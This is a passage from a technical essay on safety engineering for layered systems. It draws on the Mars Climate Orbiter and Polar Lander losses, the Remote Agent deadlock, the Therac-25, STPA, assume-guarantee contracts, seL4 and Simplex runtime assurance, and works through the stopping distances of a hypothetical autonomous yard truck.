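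The craft launched in December 1998, and other errors made the files unusable for the first four months. The navigators made their own estimates from emailed reports of when the thrusters were firing. They began using the corrected files in April 1999, and within a week they could see that something was underestimating the effect of the firings.

Several things kept the navigators from finding the error. They tracked the craft by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which reveals motion only towards or away from Earth, and most of the thrust acted sideways. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had dropped a plan to flip the craft every day to cancel the effect of sunlight, and had not told the navigators. The craft's own computer was correctly calculating the thrusters' pushes in metric units and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators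 learned of this only long after launch. The board thought that comparing these results with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the error.

After the last planned course correction, on 15 September, the navigators expected the craft to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest. Over the following week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km. About an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km, still above the 80 km that the board considered the minimum for survival. The teams discussed an emergency correction but had not prepared one. The true altitude was about 57 km. NASA lost contact on 23 September, and engineers identified the units error six days later.

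JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter team finds likely cause of loss* quotes the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, on "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error". In Voas and Miller's terms, nothing had stopped the fault. The faulty code ran at every firing, the figure was wrong every time, and the error reached the predicted course. But each error was small, and the people who noticed a discrepancy discussed it by email instead of filing a formal problem report. The board, writing partly to protect a sister craft, the Mars Polar Lander, advised that project to compare its main navigation method with others. An independent comparison is especially good at exposing a units error because the error gives the same ratio every time, whereas ordinary uncertainty varies.

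### An event in the gap

Some faults have an effect only when certain events coincide. Remote Agent was an experimental program that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft in May 1999. One part made plans, another diagnosed faults, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plans by running several tasks at once. These tasks coordinated by signalling events to each other, and a task with nothing to do slept until the next event.

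A task that is busy can miss an event, so the programmers gave each event a counter that went up with every signal. Before a task went to sleep, it checked whether the counter had changed. If it had, the task carried on working. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe what could still go wrong between two tasks, here called A and B:

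1. Task A checks the counter, finds no change and is about to sleep.
2. Task B signals an event, which raises the counter, and then waits for a signal from A.
3. Task A goes to sleep without checking the counter again.
4. Each task now waits for a signal that only the other can send.

This is a deadlock. The programmers had left out the usual fix, which is to put both the check and the start of the sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

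The counter probably made the fault harder to find, since a safeguard that works almost every time can make failures too rare for testing to detect. An event did harm only if it arrived in the brief gap between checking and sleeping. Without the counter, any event that arrived while a task was busy would have been lost, and early tests would have revealed the problem.

The team did test a great deal. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, count 580 problem reports over two years. System testing on JPL's flight testbed ran for more than 300 hours without a deadlock. In a news report on the flight, McHale quotes team member Nicola Muscettola as saying there were about 3,000 runs on Earth.

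On its first flight, Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of 17 May. Around seven the next morning, controllers saw that it had not shut down the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was healthy, but the Executive had deadlocked. By late afternoon the team had found the missing critical section and written a correction. The mission's managers decided not to send it because it had undergone too little testing and the deadlock was unlikely to happen again. Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives that Friday with the fault still in place.

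Two years earlier, Havelund and colleagues had found the same mistake, an unprotected gap between a check and a sleep, elsewhere in the Executive. They had used a model checker, a tool that works through every possible order of events in a simplified model of a program. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it revealed five errors, including the gap. After the 1997 check ended, programmers wrote the code that later failed in flight, and nobody repeated the check.

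After the flight, the group asked for the source code to see whether their tools could have caught the bug. Without being told where it was, they picked out about 700 suspicious lines and found the deadlock over a weekend. Their experience in 1997 helped a lot, because several of them recognised the pattern. The exercise is good evidence that a model checker can demonstrate such a fault once people know roughly where to look, but weaker evidence that it would have found this one unaided in the whole program.

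The 3,000 clean runs were misleading because test runs do not sample timings at random. Havelund and colleagues point out that the order in which tasks run depends on the operating system, the other tasks and many other factors that testers do not control. Thousands of runs on a testbed may repeat the same few orders.

Adding a layer changes the order of events in the layers below it. If a yard truck's job planner shares a computer with obstacle stopping, the planner's use of the processor shifts when obstacle stopping reads its sensors. The obstacle-stopping code is unchanged, but nobody has tested it with the new timing.

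### Safeguards that fail unnoticed

Engineers often give a system a spare part or a second safeguard so that it can keep working if it loses one. The loss may therefore have no visible effect, and the system keeps running with less protection than its operators think it has.

This happened in the treatment room at Tyler. The room was shielded, so the operator could learn of a patient's distress only through a video screen and an intercom. On 21 March 1986 the screen was unplugged and the intercom was broken, but treatment did not depend on them and went ahead. When the machine paused after the first burst, its display showed a dose far below the prescription. The operator was used to harmless pauses and pressed the key to proceed, just as the burned patient was getting up to go for help. The centre kept treating patients with the machine for the rest of that day. By the second accident the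 intercom was working, and the operator heard a loud noise and the patient moaning. She ran in, then fetched the physicist, who immediately took the machine out of service.

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, uses the term "latent fault" for part of this problem. A latent fault contributes to danger only in combination with another, independent fault, and neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices it within a set time. The length of that time matters a great deal, as a calculation for the yard truck shows.

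Suppose the truck has two independent brake circuits, either of which can stop it, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing on any given day. If mechanics check both circuits every morning and repair any failure, the truck loses its brakes only when both circuits fail on the same day. The chance of that in a year is about 1 in 270,000. If nobody checks until the annual service, each circuit has a 3.6% chance of failing during the year, and the chance that both fail is about 1 in 780, roughly 350 times as high with the same parts. Both figures assume that the circuits fail independently. A shared cause of failure, such as contaminated brake fluid, would raise both.

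The standard's definition mentions the driver, which matters when a company removes the driver. A driver may notice that the pedal travels further than usual or that the truck pulls to one side. With no one aboard, the same fault becomes latent unless engineers add a sensor or an automatic test to detect it. This can happen even if the hardware and software have not changed since the supervised trials.

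Safeguards also affect how people interpret evidence. The psychologist James Reason argued in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) that defences in depth make a system more opaque to the people who run it, so weaknesses can build up unnoticed. For example, in December 1985 a patient at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed stripes of reddened skin after treatment on a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. The staff considered a reaction to chemotherapy and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. AECL, the manufacturer, had modified the machine that September and claimed that the changes improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, given such an improvement, the staff did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned. They recorded the cause as unknown. They did not investigate again until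 after a second overdose at the hospital in 1987, when they concluded that the first patient had also received an overdose.

### What bug studies have counted

Famous accidents don't show how common these mechanisms are, so researchers have tried to find out by classifying large numbers of bugs. An early example, Robyn Lutz's 1993 study of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, covered 387 software errors found during integration and system testing. She found that the errors that affected safety came most often from mistaken requirements and misunderstandings of the software's interfaces with the rest of the system.

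Results from driverless cars look different at first. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) examines Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. The researchers searched accepted code changes for bug-related words, and two of them examined each match. Of the 499 bugs they classified, 28% came from wrongly implemented algorithms and 27% from configuration, which includes problems with building and installing the software. Another 11 bugs (about 2%) came from misused interfaces and 6 (about 1%) from concurrency, the category closest to Remote Agent's deadlock. The total includes some duplicates, and removing them reduces Autoware's count from 256 to 211.

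Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, looked specifically for bugs in the interactions between parts. They studied ten projects built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework in which separate programs exchange messages. Of 1,402 closed reports labelled as bugs, they confirmed 364 (about a quarter) as interaction bugs and analysed a random sample of 121. In that sample, 69% involved interactions between software parts, 15% between software and hardware, and 17% between the robot and its surroundings.

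The gap between 2% and a quarter comes mostly from different definitions. Garcia and colleagues sorted bugs by the mistake in the code, so they might well have filed the Mars orbiter's missing conversion under numerical errors. Chen and colleagues counted mismatched names, bad timing, faulty collision checks and much else as interaction bugs. They also found their candidates by searching for words such as "topic" and "hardware", so their figure doesn't measure how common such bugs are in robot software generally.

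One of the 121 bugs crashed a program when it compared two times stored in different formats, a smaller version of the orbiter's units error. In another, a navigation program deleted an old map just as an incoming laser scan caused another part of the program to read that map. Poor synchronisation of this kind caused 12 of the bugs, and misuse of message formats caused 17.

Other samples suggest that interfaces deserve attention. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study by Tang and colleagues of 235 bugs in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that works with many models of car. Bugs in the interface with those cars were the largest category, at 31%. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examines 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware. Fixes to the flow of data through the software appear 364 times among the 2,473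 recorded symptoms, spread across many kinds, although some of that data flows within a single part.

Software that has been mathematically proven correct can still contain defects if the proof relies on false assumptions. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs caused by such assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code.

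All these samples are limited to bugs that someone noticed, understood and usually fixed, so they leave out defects that stayed hidden. Garcia and colleagues found few reports of concurrency errors and concluded that such errors are probably infrequent. The Remote Agent case suggests another explanation, that people rarely see these errors and struggle to reproduce them when they do.

Newer collections can make the bias stronger. The ROBUST dataset (2024) contains 221 bugs from seven ROS-based systems, with each faulty version rebuilt so that other researchers can run it. *Robo-SWE* (2026) collects robot software fixes as exercises for AI coding agents, with a median fix of 30 changed lines in two files. Both are useful for testing repair tools, but bugs that appear once in thousands of runs make poor exercises, so such collections are likely to contain few of them.

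Researchers can also search for unreported bugs. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a tool that generates varied driving scenes in simulation and monitors the complete driving system for collisions and traffic violations. It found 17 previously unknown bugs in Autoware and three in the simulator. *Txt2Sce* (2025), which generates test scenes from written reports, exposed a mismatch between two of Autoware's planners. When the car started in the opposite lane, one planner split the route into several paths, the other mishandled their numbering, and the system crashed. Both planners could handle the usual starting position, so an ordinary test would have missed the fault.

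Companies that test driverless cars on public roads in California have to report when the automated system disengages. These reports show roughly which function fell short, such as perception or planning, but not the underlying cause. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) examined reports from 2022 and 2023 and found distinct descriptions in only 4% of them. The human driver initiated 86% of the disengagements on average, sometimes purely as a precaution.

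Bug studies also leave out failures in which the software does exactly what its developers intended. Leveson and Turner note that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors. They write that most accidents involving computers came from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and conditions that nobody had planned for. The yard truck's specification has an omission of this kind because it overlooks low forklift forks, so the truck's developers may have no bug to report.

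## Setting requirements from the top and guarantees from the bottom

A team can test every layer thoroughly and still build a dangerous machine, as Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). A part is reliable if it keeps meeting its own requirements, but safety depends on how the parts affect each other and the people around them. Leveson therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, which engineers have to control at that level. In her example, a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front. The brakes haven't failed, but they aren't enough to prevent the crash.

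Leveson uses the term "component interaction accident" for a loss in which every part works as specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes one involving a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow in 2012. Its thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft on the runway, would not deploy until switches registered weight on the wheels. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and raised engine power to stop sooner. The engines pushed the aircraft forwards instead, and it hit a highway embankment.

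Leveson concludes that bottom-up reliability analysis is the wrong tool for safety. One of her targets is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. Her conclusion is the strongest objection to working purely from the bottom up. Low-level tests are still useful, since broken brakes are dangerous, but a brake test can't establish that the engineers required enough of the brakes. To find that out, someone has to start from the harm the whole truck could do.

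### Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared on 3 December 1999, ten weeks after its sister craft, the Mars Climate Orbiter. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the lander was supposed to descend first on a parachute and then on engines. Its three legs would unfold about 1,500 metres up, and a magnetic sensor in each would signal contact with the ground. The lander might tip over if its software didn't stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row from one leg as a touchdown.

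Unfolding a leg jolted its sensor, which typically gave a false signal lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds. Any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to produce two positive readings.

The system engineers had written a requirement that should have made this harmless. It told the software to start reading the sensors before the craft entered the atmosphere, which would keep the processor's workload constant, but not to use the readings until the craft was 12 metres above the surface. They later raised this height to 40 metres. The software's own specification included the instruction to start early and left out the instruction to wait. Neither document mentioned the false signals. The result was a sequence in which each step looked reasonable:

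1. A leg unfolds, its sensor gives a false signal, and the software records a touchdown.
2. The signal stops, but the record remains.
3. At 40 metres, the software checks for sensors that are stuck on. The sensor now reads correctly, so it passes.
4. The software can now act on touchdowns. It finds the old record and shuts down the engines.

The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second at that point and would have hit the ground at about 22. For the next lander, engineers fixed the fault by adding one line of code to clear the record.

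The team came close to finding the fault several times. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 revealed the false signals. Two weeks later, colleagues reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998 the team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were miswired because of a mistake in a drawing. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but nobody unfolded the legs again. The team also tested the software with a sensor stuck on. The software handled this correctly, which gave the engineers some confidence in it. Nobody found the fault until someone testing the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down.

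The lander sent no data during its descent, so this explanation remains an inference. In two later tests under Mars-like temperatures, at least one leg gave a signal that would have stopped the engines. *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, published by SpaceNews, calls the evidence compelling but adds that other causes remain possible.

Leveson writes that the legs and the software both performed as specified, so no component failed. The software did meet its own specification, but the system engineers had forbidden the use of sensor readings at that height. The handbook also attributes the early start to a decision by the software engineers, whereas JPL's report traces it to the system requirement. The system engineers had therefore written two instructions that were sound together, and losing one made the other dangerous. A good requirement set at the top gives no protection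 unless it reaches the layer that has to implement it, along with a test. JPL's report notes that the lost instruction was also missing from the list of requirements that the system tests had to verify.

### Deriving requirements from hazards

Leveson developed a method for deriving such requirements called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps:

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss in the worst surroundings, such as a truck too close to a person. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as a minimum distance.
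2. They draw a control structure, which is a diagram of who or what commands each part and what feedback comes back.
3. They consider how each command could be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, present when it does harm, badly timed, or the wrong length.
4. They look for reasons why each unsafe command might occur, or why a safe one might not take effect.

STPA differs most from listing broken parts in its fourth step, because a controller can give a harmful command when its model of the world is wrong. In the handbook's main example, a computer applies an aircraft's brakes automatically after landing. To prevent skidding, it releases and reapplies them in quick pulses. A wheel may briefly stop turning during these pulses, and the computer may register that the aircraft has stopped and end braking, even though the speed sensor is accurate and the brakes work. The analysts can then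 write a requirement that a momentary reading of zero must not end braking.

For the yard truck, the same questions produce requirements for several layers:

| Unsafe command | Requirement | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| No stop command when a forklift's low forks are in the path | Detect forks as well as tall objects | Obstacle stopping |
| Brakes release while someone is still in front of the truck | Hold the truck at rest until the path is clear | Braking |
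| Speed too high for the distance the sensors can cover | Command only speeds from which the truck can stop within that distance | Route following |

Nobody could have found the last requirement by examining route following alone, since it depends on the sensors and the brakes.

STPA might have saved the Mars Polar Lander. "Engine shutdown before touchdown" is an obvious entry for the third step, and the fourth would have prompted analysts to look for false touchdown signals, though this is easy to say in hindsight. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed the method, Thomas is a close colleague, and the comparisons they cite are presentations at STPA workshops, so the claim warrants some caution.

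Older methods can also find software faults. In fault tree analysis, engineers start with an unwanted event and work backwards to its possible causes. After the lander disappeared, such an analysis revealed a second software fault, which could have stopped the craft from switching to its backup radio receiver. JPL's report suggests doing the analysis before planning the tests.

STPA can also produce more requirements than a team can easily handle. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) puts the number at up to a few thousand for a complex system such as a helicopter operation, and says that teams lack frameworks for deciding which matter most. Staging lets them sort the requirements by the first stage at which each applies. It also helps that analysts can word the requirements as tests, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) notes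 in applying STPA to a medical robot.

### Contracts between layers

Once every layer has requirements, engineers can use interface contracts to combine the evidence that each layer meets its requirements. These contracts pair each layer's guarantees with the assumptions they depend on. The contract for the yard truck's brakes might guarantee a certain deceleration, provided the load is below a maximum and the ground is level.

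Computer scientists write ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩ to mean that component *M* guarantees *G* as long as assumption *A* holds. The basic assume-guarantee rule combines two such statements:

- If ⟨*A*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*B*⟩
- and ⟨*B*⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*C*⟩,
- then ⟨*A*⟩ *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ ⟨*C*⟩.

The symbol ∥ means that the two components run together. If the first component guarantees what the second assumes, the pair guarantees what the second guarantees and assumes only what the first assumes. Engineers can therefore check each component separately instead of examining every combination of their internal states. The first component's guarantee must be at least as strong as the second's assumption. For example, a sensor that reports obstacles at 12 metres satisfies a layer that needs them reported at 7 metres, but not one that needs them reported at 16.

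The rule works in one direction, from *M*₁ to *M*₂, and fails if each component's guarantee depends on the other's. In the Remote Agent deadlock, each task would have sent its signal if the other had sent one first, so both guarantees were true even though both tasks waited forever.

A physical system can have the same problem. Suppose the yard truck's sensor detects obstacles early as long as the truck does not tip forward under hard braking, and the truck brakes gently as long as the sensor detects obstacles early. Together, these contracts do not guarantee that the truck will always brake gently and detect obstacles early. If a person steps out from behind a trailer, the truck has to brake hard, which tips the sensor towards the ground. The sensor then detects the next obstacle late, and the truck has to brake hard again. Neither layer has broken its contract, because the condition in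 each contract no longer held.

Engineers can still reason about such loops by working step by step through time. They show that both conditions hold at the start, and that if both have held up to one moment, each component will meet its own guarantee at the next. The conditions then hold at every later moment. This argument can prove that something bad never happens, but not that something good eventually happens, because each component can keep waiting for the other to act first, as in the deadlock. For the truck, the argument also has to cover the person behind the trailer, since an outside disturbance can break one of the conditions at any moment.

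Contracts cover only the interactions that somebody has written down. According to Leveson and Thomas, analysing a system part by part works if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, have no feedback loops or other indirect effects on each other, and interact in ways that analysts can examine one pair of parts at a time. Assume-guarantee reasoning relaxes some of these conditions, because a contract can describe how one part depends on another, but only if somebody has noticed the dependency.

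*DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, 90 seconds after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod had flown since 1969, and the manufacturer had added air-to-air refuelling in 1982. Fuel leaked around the refuelling equipment and touched an exposed part of a duct carrying air at 470 °C. By design, the fuel and hot-air systems exchanged nothing, so someone writing a contract for either would have had no obvious reason to mention the other. The aircraft had a safety case, and the official inquiry concluded that a properly prepared one would have prevented the loss. *DesCert* recommends designs that allow simple arguments. Here that means keeping fuel and heat sources physically apart, which an inspector can check without understanding the rest of the aircraft.

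### The yard truck at 8 metres per second

To find out whether the yard truck can run at the speed its owner wants, engineers can calculate the distance *d* that it needs to stop from speed *v*:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Here *t* is the delay between detecting an obstacle and the brakes taking hold, and *a* is the deceleration once they do. The first term is the distance the truck covers during the delay, and the second is its braking distance. The obstacle-stopping and braking layers together guarantee a delay of no more than 0.4 seconds, and the brakes guarantee 2.5 metres per second squared. Obstacle stopping guarantees detection out to 12 metres.

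| | At 5 m/s | At 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the delay | 2 m | 3.2 m |
| Distance while braking | 5 m | 12.8 m |
| Total stopping distance | 7 m | 16 m |
| Guaranteed detection range | 12 m | 12 m |
| Margin | 5 m | −4 m |

If the truck were travelling at 8 metres per second when it detected an obstacle 12 metres away, it would hit the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second (16 km/h). The sensor, the brakes and the route follower would all still meet their contracts and pass their old tests. But the contracts are no longer compatible, because the truck needs a detection range of 16 metres at this speed and the sensor provides only 12.

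The calculation also helps the engineers compare remedies. A faster computer can't solve the problem alone, because braking takes 12.8 metres even with no delay. Either a sensor with a guaranteed range of 16 metres or brakes with a guaranteed deceleration of just over 3.6 metres per second squared would be enough, though the trailers' loads would have to withstand the harder braking. With the present equipment, the highest speed that satisfies the contracts is about 6.8 metres per second, which might be fast enough for the owner.

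A road trial might not reveal any of this. The sensor guarantees detection at 12 metres in the worst conditions it was designed for, but on a clear day it may detect a trailer at 30 metres. The truck could run at 8 metres per second for weeks without a close call, until somebody in dark clothing crossed its path in the rain.

The record at 5 metres per second is also weak evidence of how well the brakes work, because with a 5-metre margin the truck could lose half its braking force and still stop within 12 metres. Engineers who want to rely on the brakes at higher speeds have to measure deceleration directly.

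The formula itself assumes that the obstacle stays still. At 5 metres per second the truck takes 2.4 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 3.6 metres in that time, so the truck needs to detect them at 10.6 metres, which it can. A forklift approaching at 3 metres per second would raise the required distance to 14.2 metres. Even the present speed is therefore acceptable only if forklift drivers give way. The contract should state this as an assumption about the yard, and the owner has to make it true with rules and training.

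### Proving a lower layer correct

A formal proof can cover all of a layer's behaviour, within a mathematical model of the software and the computer, whereas tests only sample it. The best-known low layer with such a proof is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices).

*The Proof*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that the kernel's binary code, which the processor runs, implements the behaviour in its specification "and nothing more". The specification and the binary also have integrity, meaning that a program can't change data without permission, and confidentiality, meaning that it can't read data without permission. The group completed the first proof of correctness in 2009. It warns that a proof establishes exactly what people stated, which may differ from what they wanted,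 so a proof provides verification but not validation.

Like any other contract, the proof also has assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists several, including correct startup code and hardware that behaves as modeled. *HYDRA* (2017), which describes a security system built on seL4, adds two that matter in vehicles. One is that direct memory access is switched off or trusted, because it lets a device such as a camera write to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty camera could overwrite data that the kernel is supposed to protect. The other is that programs can't learn secrets from how long operations take. The seL4 project advises concerned readers to worry more about the assumptions than the proof, and the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in other verified systems support that advice.

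If the yard truck ran on seL4, its engineers could show that a fault in the job planner cannot overwrite obstacle stopping's data, but they would still need evidence that obstacle stopping responds in time. *It's Time* (2016) reports that researchers have calculated the longest time seL4's own operations can take on one family of processors, and it proposes mechanisms to protect critical programs' share of processor time. The kernel accounts for only part of the truck's 0.4 seconds. The rest comes from the sensor, the obstacle-stopping software and the brakes, which no proof about the kernel covers.

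The US defence research agency DARPA tested this approach on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Kathleen Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter that everyone could use. Specialists then applied the tools to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself, which only Boeing's engineers could access. A "Red Team" of professional hackers assessed the security of both aircraft.

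The work reached the helicopter gradually. According to a timeline in Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, seL4 was running on the Little Bird's platform by March 2014, and the helicopter flew with seL4 on its mission computer in July 2015. The next month, the researchers gave the Red Team a quadcopter whose seL4 computer also ran Linux, an ordinary operating system, for the hackers to attack. Nobody had to trust Linux as long as the kernel isolated it from everything else.

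*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 flight in Mesa, Arizona. The Little Bird flew a routine mission while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the aircraft's safe operation. A safety pilot was aboard, as US aviation rules required, but did not touch the controls.

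The flight is good evidence that isolation works in a real aircraft. A hostile program also tests isolation harder than a defective one would, because it is designed to find weaknesses. But the researchers had proved only properties of the kernel. Boeing still depended on ordinary engineering and years of earlier flights to ensure that the helicopter would avoid hills and land safely. The test also covered only the attacks that the hackers tried.

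### Combining evidence for the whole machine

A verified kernel makes larger proofs easier because it limits how the programs above it can interact. NICTA, an Australian research centre that worked on seL4, proposed using this to reason about systems with millions of lines of code. Engineers would verify only the components that safety or security depends on, rely on the kernel to contain the rest, and combine the proofs. The idea is still moving into practice. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports a first integration of seL4 with its mission software for air vehicles, as part of a later DARPA programme.

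Shankar and colleagues also work from the top down. They break the requirements for a piece of software into contracts for its components and use automated tools to produce evidence that the code meets them. Their example is a module that detects and recovers from certain failures in a small drone. One of their tools labels each number with what it represents, so that a program can't use airspeed where it needs speed over the ground. Ordinary software would accept either, since both are numbers. Similar labels for units could have exposed the Mars Climate Orbiter's error.

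Contracts like these suit questions with precise answers. Michael Fisher and colleagues, in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2021), propose dividing an autonomous system's decisions into three layers so that certifiers can treat each layer differently. The reactions layer handles low-level control and immediate responses to the surroundings. The regulations layer applies written rules. The principles layer deals with situations that the rules don't cover or where following them would do harm. For the yard truck, braking for an obstacle is a reaction, and keeping to the yard's speed limit is a regulation. Deciding whether to leave its marked route to let an ambulance through would fall under the principles layer.

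This division helps identify who has to supply each requirement. Engineers can derive a stopping distance from physics, and the yard's owner can write down the right-of-way rules. Correct answers are much harder to define in the top layer, so a proof there may show only that the truck follows a principle somebody chose. Lower layers can also have gaps, since engineers may be unable to write a precise guarantee for a learned perception system.

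Proofs, tests and inspections therefore have to support one argument together. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) say that collecting evidence from each stage of development is no longer enough for manufacturers to release automated vehicles. They need an argument that explains how each piece of evidence reduces risk, and separate reasons for trusting each step. The yard truck's brake and sensor test reports could all be in order, and only the argument connecting them would reveal the missing 4 metres.

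The safety argument also has to be updated when the evidence for it changes. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues describe a tool they built that rewrites parts of the argument when the results of a formal analysis change. They tried it on a scenario in which a wheeled robot patrols a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a higher one. The tool updates the argument automatically for one of the two kinds of analysis they used, but people still have to link the results of the other by hand.

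Their design also marks the claims that depend on assumptions about sensors or surroundings, so that a monitor can check those assumptions while the robot works and reopen a claim if its assumptions fail. So far they have implemented only the design stage. On the yard truck, such a monitor could measure deceleration at every stop and reopen the claim about stopping distance as soon as deceleration fell below 2.5 metres per second squared.

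## A trusted fallback beneath an untrusted function

Some functions are too complex for precise contracts or proofs, and others come from suppliers who won't share the source code. Engineers can still use such a function if something simpler can override it. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the untrusted function as it runs and switches to a trusted fallback before the system crosses a safety limit.

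Engineers assure the fallback first, then the monitor and the switch, and only then connect the complex function. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the resulting system to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The learner can practise in traffic because the instructor already knows how to drive and can take over.

The yard truck has most of the parts for this design. Braking can serve as the fallback, obstacle stopping as the monitor, and route following as the untrusted function. Even if the engineers can't prove that a learned route follower always steers sensibly, they may be able to show that the truck stops before it hits anything.

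### Recoverable states and the switching rule

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. A decision module chooses between a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified and a simpler one that engineers trust. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues on safely upgrading control systems while they run. According to *S3A* (2012), early uses included remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics.

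The switch has to happen while the fallback can still prevent harm. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. Engineers therefore need to define two sets of states:

- Admissible states satisfy every safety limit at this moment. The car is in one until it touches the wall.
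- Recoverable states are admissible states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits from then on.

For the yard truck, a state consists of its speed *v* and its distance *s* from the nearest obstacle ahead. With the 0.4-second delay and the guaranteed deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, the stopping-distance formula makes a state recoverable if

*s* ≥ 0.4*v* + *v*²/5

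At 5 metres per second, *s* has to be at least 7 metres. The decision module then applies the same rule at every check:

1. Predict the state at the next check if the untrusted function's command goes through.
2. If that state is recoverable, let the command through.
3. Otherwise, switch to the fallback.

A system that starts in a recoverable state will stay in one, because each command that goes through leads to another recoverable state and the fallback keeps the system in recoverable states. This holds whatever the untrusted function commands, so engineers can show it without understanding that function.

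Suppose the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds. At 5 metres per second, the truck covers 0.5 metres between checks. If the monitor measures 7.4 metres and does nothing, the truck will be 6.9 metres from the obstacle at the next check and unable to stop in time. The monitor therefore has to trigger the brakes as soon as it measures less than 7.5 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general form of this margin, in which the recoverable set is shrunk by an amount based on how fast the state can change and how long the system waits between checks.

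The 7.5 metres does not include sensor error or movement by the obstacle. The total is much larger if the sensor can overestimate distances by up to 0.3 metres and the obstacle may be a person walking towards the truck at 1.5 metres per second.

| Allowance at 5 m/s | Distance |
|---|---|
| Stopping distance | 7 m |
| Travel before the next check | 0.5 m |
| Sensor error | 0.3 m |
| Person approaching for 2.5 seconds | 3.75 m |
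| Total | 11.55 m |

This is just within the sensor's guaranteed range of 12 metres, but the calculation holds only if the truck never exceeds 5 metres per second. If a faulty route follower could take it to 6 metres per second, the stopping distance alone would rise to 9.6 metres, so the trusted layers have to enforce the speed limit as well as detect obstacles.

With a threshold of 11.55 metres, the truck would stop unnecessarily for parked trailers that its route turns away from in good time. The engineers could use a smaller distance for trailers than for people, but the monitor would then have to tell them apart, and the engineers were trying to keep difficult judgements such as object recognition out of the trusted layers.

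For more complicated machines, finding the recoverable set is the hard part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) identifies it as the constraint on any safe switching rule. Engineers can calculate the whole set in advance. This makes the checks quick but is impractical for systems with many variables. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback's path at every check and test whether it ends somewhere safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that these predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

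Simulating the path also lets engineers use a fallback that nobody has proved safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that proof with checks during operation. If the fallback fails to produce a new safe path, the system follows the last one that passed. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. Safety now depends on the checker and its model of how the aircraft fly, so engineers still have to assure both before anything else.

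### The aircraft standard

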